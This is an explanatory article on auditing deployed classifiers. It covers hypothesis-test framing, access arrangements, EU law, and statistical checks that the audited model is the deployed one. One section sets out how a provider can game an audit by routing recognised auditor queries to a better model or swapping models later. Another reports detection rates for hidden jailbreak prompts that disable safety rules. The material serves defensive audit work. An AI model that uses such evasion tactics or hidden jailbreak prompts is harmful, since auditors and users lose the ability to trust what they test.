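Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a contract allows a calibration error of at most 0.05. If the auditor presumes the classifier complies, a provider can pass by hiding the scores, because labels alone almost never prove a violation. If the auditor presumes it doesn't comply, the provider has a reason to release the scores. The provider would pass if they showed the error was probably below 0.04, but not if they showed only that it was probably below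 0.07.

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, doesn't specify whether a tool is presumed fair or unfair. The city's rules require enough data to make the audit "statistically significant". Cen and Alur object that a test can reject a presumption but can't confirm one. If the tool is presumed fair and is fair, more data won't produce a significant result. An employer also has an incentive to supply as little data as possible.

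### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Tests it allows | What it exposes | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public interface as it is | Error rates and label-based tests of attacks, membership and copying | Nothing beyond what customers can get | Mainly the auditor, and other people can repeat the tests |
| Scores for the auditor only | The same, plus calibration, abstention rules and score-based attacks | Scores that make copying and membership inference easier | The provider to send the real scores, and the auditor to keep them secret |
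| A threshold-question endpoint | Average calibration error and Brier score | One bit per query | The provider to answer truthfully |
| Calibration computed by the provider | The agreed summary figures | Those figures, and the auditor's test data to the provider | The provider for both the scores and the arithmetic |
| A secure environment | All of these, plus gradient-based attacks and tests on training records | Parameters and perhaps training data, to the auditor's staff | The auditor to keep secrets, and the provider to supply the deployed model |

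An auditor who receives private scores can send the same images through an ordinary customer account and check that the top labels match. Matching labels don't prove that the product uses the same scores, because the provider could have changed the temperature for the auditor, which changes the scores but not the top labels. If the product uses its confidence to pass doubtful scans to a doctor, the auditor can also check that it passes on the scans with low reported scores.

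The threshold endpoint can work with any number of classes if it returns whether the confidence in the top label is at least $t$. That label is either right or wrong, so the one-bit estimators for two-class problems apply. For 10,000 images, the replies contain at most 1.25 kilobytes of information, while full probability vectors for 1,000 classes would take 40 megabytes. The provider should refuse repeated questions about the same image because they would allow a binary search for its confidence.

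If the provider computes calibration itself, the auditor should withhold the true labels until the provider has committed to its scores. Otherwise the provider could fit a new temperature to the test images and report the improved result. The provider can commit by handing over a cryptographic hash of its score file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. An independent person can later check the file against the code. The auditor should also ask for the number of correct predictions in each confidence bin. If these add up to 8,410 but the public labels were right on 8,200 images, the provider has made a mistake or used a different model.

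Casper and colleagues describe several secure environments for audits. The provider can run the auditor's programs on its own servers, so the parameters never leave. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. Auditors can also work at the provider's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which are common in financial auditing, reduce the risk of leaks. Designing a remote interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem, because some seemingly harmless outputs can let an auditor reconstruct the parameters.

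For most classifiers, the best compromise seems to be giving auditors the scores privately and checking them against the public interface. This fills the largest gap in what auditors can see without exposing the parameters. A secure environment is worth the extra trouble when a successful attack could seriously harm people.

### Access under EU law

The EU's AI Act gives regulators a right to more than the public interface. According to the European Commission's page *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention scores, but "other technical means" seems broad enough to cover them.

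An implementing regulation on these evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers the technical means by which providers must grant access. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that the draft would have let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, but the draft is weak evidence of what the final rules require.

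These powers won't help most classifier auditors. They belong to the Commission and its experts, and they cover only models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the definition on the Future of Life Institute's site. A large language model used as a classifier could qualify, but a photo classifier with 1,000 classes would not. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms, and these audits could cover the platforms' moderation classifiers. Other auditors usually have to negotiate access by contract.

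### How a provider can game an audit

A provider that recognizes an auditor could send the auditor's queries to a better model. It can recognize an auditor by the account name, by photos from a well-known test set, or by the thousands of nearly identical images in an adversarial search. The private arrangements in the table make this easier because the provider knows who is asking. Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system would behave in practice is therefore too strong, and they list manipulation as a concern in their discussion of future work.

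A provider can also change the model after the audit, which is the risk that Yan and Zhang's manipulation-proof audits limit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study how well that approach works for more flexible two-class models. As before, the measure is the difference between two groups' approval rates, and the new model must repeat the old one's answers to the auditor. If the provider's type of model can fit any set of answers, the largest possible gap between two models that both match the audit is

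$$2 - (\text{share of group 1 queried} + \text{share of group 0 queried})$$

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the auditor queries 100 from each and finds that the model approves half of each sample. A new model could give the same answers for those people but approve the other 900 in group 1 and reject the other 900 in group 0. The approval rates would then be 95% and 5%, a difference of 0.90. Doing the reverse would give −0.90, so the possible range is 1.8 wide.

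This formula depends only on the shares. No strategy for choosing queries can give a better guarantee than random sampling, because the answer for one person reveals nothing about the answer for anyone else. An auditor of a photo service can query only a tiny share of all possible photos, so the guarantee is almost useless there.

Godinot and colleagues extend the claim to models that can fit any answers to the audited inputs while making few errors elsewhere. Their lower bound for this case is zero or less when the auditor queries the same share of each group, so it doesn't prove the claim. The claim still seems right if the error rate is very low, because such a model could do almost everything in the example above.

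Their experiments used three datasets of student, criminal justice and income records, and the audit covered 10% of each. Models that could fit more arbitrary answers left more room for manipulation. The most flexible models came close to the maximum on the student and income data, but the effect was smaller on the criminal justice data. Linear models left very little room on the two larger datasets.

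The auditor can reduce this risk by testing again with new inputs. Resending the old inputs doesn't help, because the new model gives the same answers to them as the old one did. Suppose a classifier's error rate was 6% in the audit and is now 20%. A sample of 100 new images would produce 12 or more errors about 99% of the time at the new rate, but only about 2% of the time at the old one. These checks should use ordinary accounts, unpublished images and unannounced dates.

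### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

A provider may also replace a model with a cheaper one, for example a quantized version, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, test for this in language models. The auditor needs an authentic copy of the model to run locally, so in practice the test is limited to models whose parameters are public. It works like this:

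1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each.
2. Generate 100 replies to each prompt with the local copy, using the same settings.
3. Score every reply by how far down the local model ranks each token in it, averaging the logarithms of the ranks.
4. Find the position of the service's reply among the 100 local ones, from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), and break ties at random.
5. Test whether the 100 positions are spread evenly.

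If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall at any position, but the positions cluster near 1 if a substitute tends to pick tokens that the authentic model ranks lower. "Rank" here means a token's place in the local model's list of possible next tokens, so the service doesn't have to return a ranking.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of the queries to a substitute. The table shows the detection rate averaged over that range, and includes an earlier test that compares the text of the replies. A test that flagged providers only at its permitted false-alarm rate of 5% would score 0.05.

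| Substitute | Rank-based test | Text comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompts (six cases) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank-based test is good at finding hidden instructions that switch off a model's safety rules, and fairly good at finding 4-bit quantized versions. It detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral no better than chance, so a pass doesn't rule out mild quantization.

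The test flagged Llama in 96% of trials on Nebius and 99% on Novita, both commercial hosts, but in only 9% when the same model ran on a different local graphics card. This is strong evidence that the hosted versions behaved differently, but the cause could be quantization, different software or different settings. The text comparison flagged Mistral on a third host every time because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked.

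The method doesn't suit a deterministic image classifier, because a local copy would give the same label all 100 times. An auditor with an authentic copy can compare its labels directly with the replies, preferably on photos for which the copy's top two classes are nearly tied. For a 95% chance of catching a substitute that changes 1% of labels on ordinary photos and 20% on nearly tied ones, the auditor needs about 300 ordinary photos or 14 nearly tied ones. Without an authentic copy, the auditor can only check whether replies stay consistent between accounts and over time.

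### An audit statement

Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the result. The following statement describes an invented photo service:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Independent laboratory, paid by the provider |
| Access | Ordinary customer account; the provider knew about the audit but not the account, images or dates |
| Output format | Five ordered labels from 1,000 classes, without scores |
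| Dates | 7–25 September 2026 |
| Settings | "Stable" model, list length 5, image files of 224 by 224 pixels |
| Test images | Random sample of 5,000 unpublished customer photos, with true labels from two experts |
| Query budget | 5,000 for errors, 300 for repeats and up to 492,000 for attacks |
| Measured | Top-1 error 18.0% (margin 1.1 points); top-5 error 4.0% (margin 0.5 points) |
| Bounded | Robust accuracy at most 67% on 200 of the photos, at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05; log loss at least 0.20 |
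| Unmeasured | Calibration, performance at other thresholds, leakage about training data, ease of copying |
| Model check | 300 photos resent from a second account got the same labels; this would miss a change of temperature |

The statement should also list every comparison the auditor made, including those that found nothing. Cen and Alur warn that repeated testing produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if nothing is wrong.

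For attacks that mostly failed, the auditor could write:

> Three attacks changed the label of 30 of the 164 photos that the classifier had labelled correctly. Each attack used up to 1,000 queries per photo, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. The same attacks changed the label of 97% of photos on an ordinary local ResNet-50 with the same reply format. The other 134 photos may still have adversarial versions that these attacks did not find.

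A provider might summarize this audit as follows:

> An independent audit confirmed that our classifier is well calibrated and secure against adversarial attacks.

The auditor never measured calibration, and the attacks succeeded on some photos. An accurate summary would be:

> In September 2026, our classifier labelled 82% of 5,000 customer photos correctly. The auditor could not check its calibration because the service returns no scores. Attacks changed the label of 18% of the correctly labelled photos they were tried on, and stronger attacks might change more.
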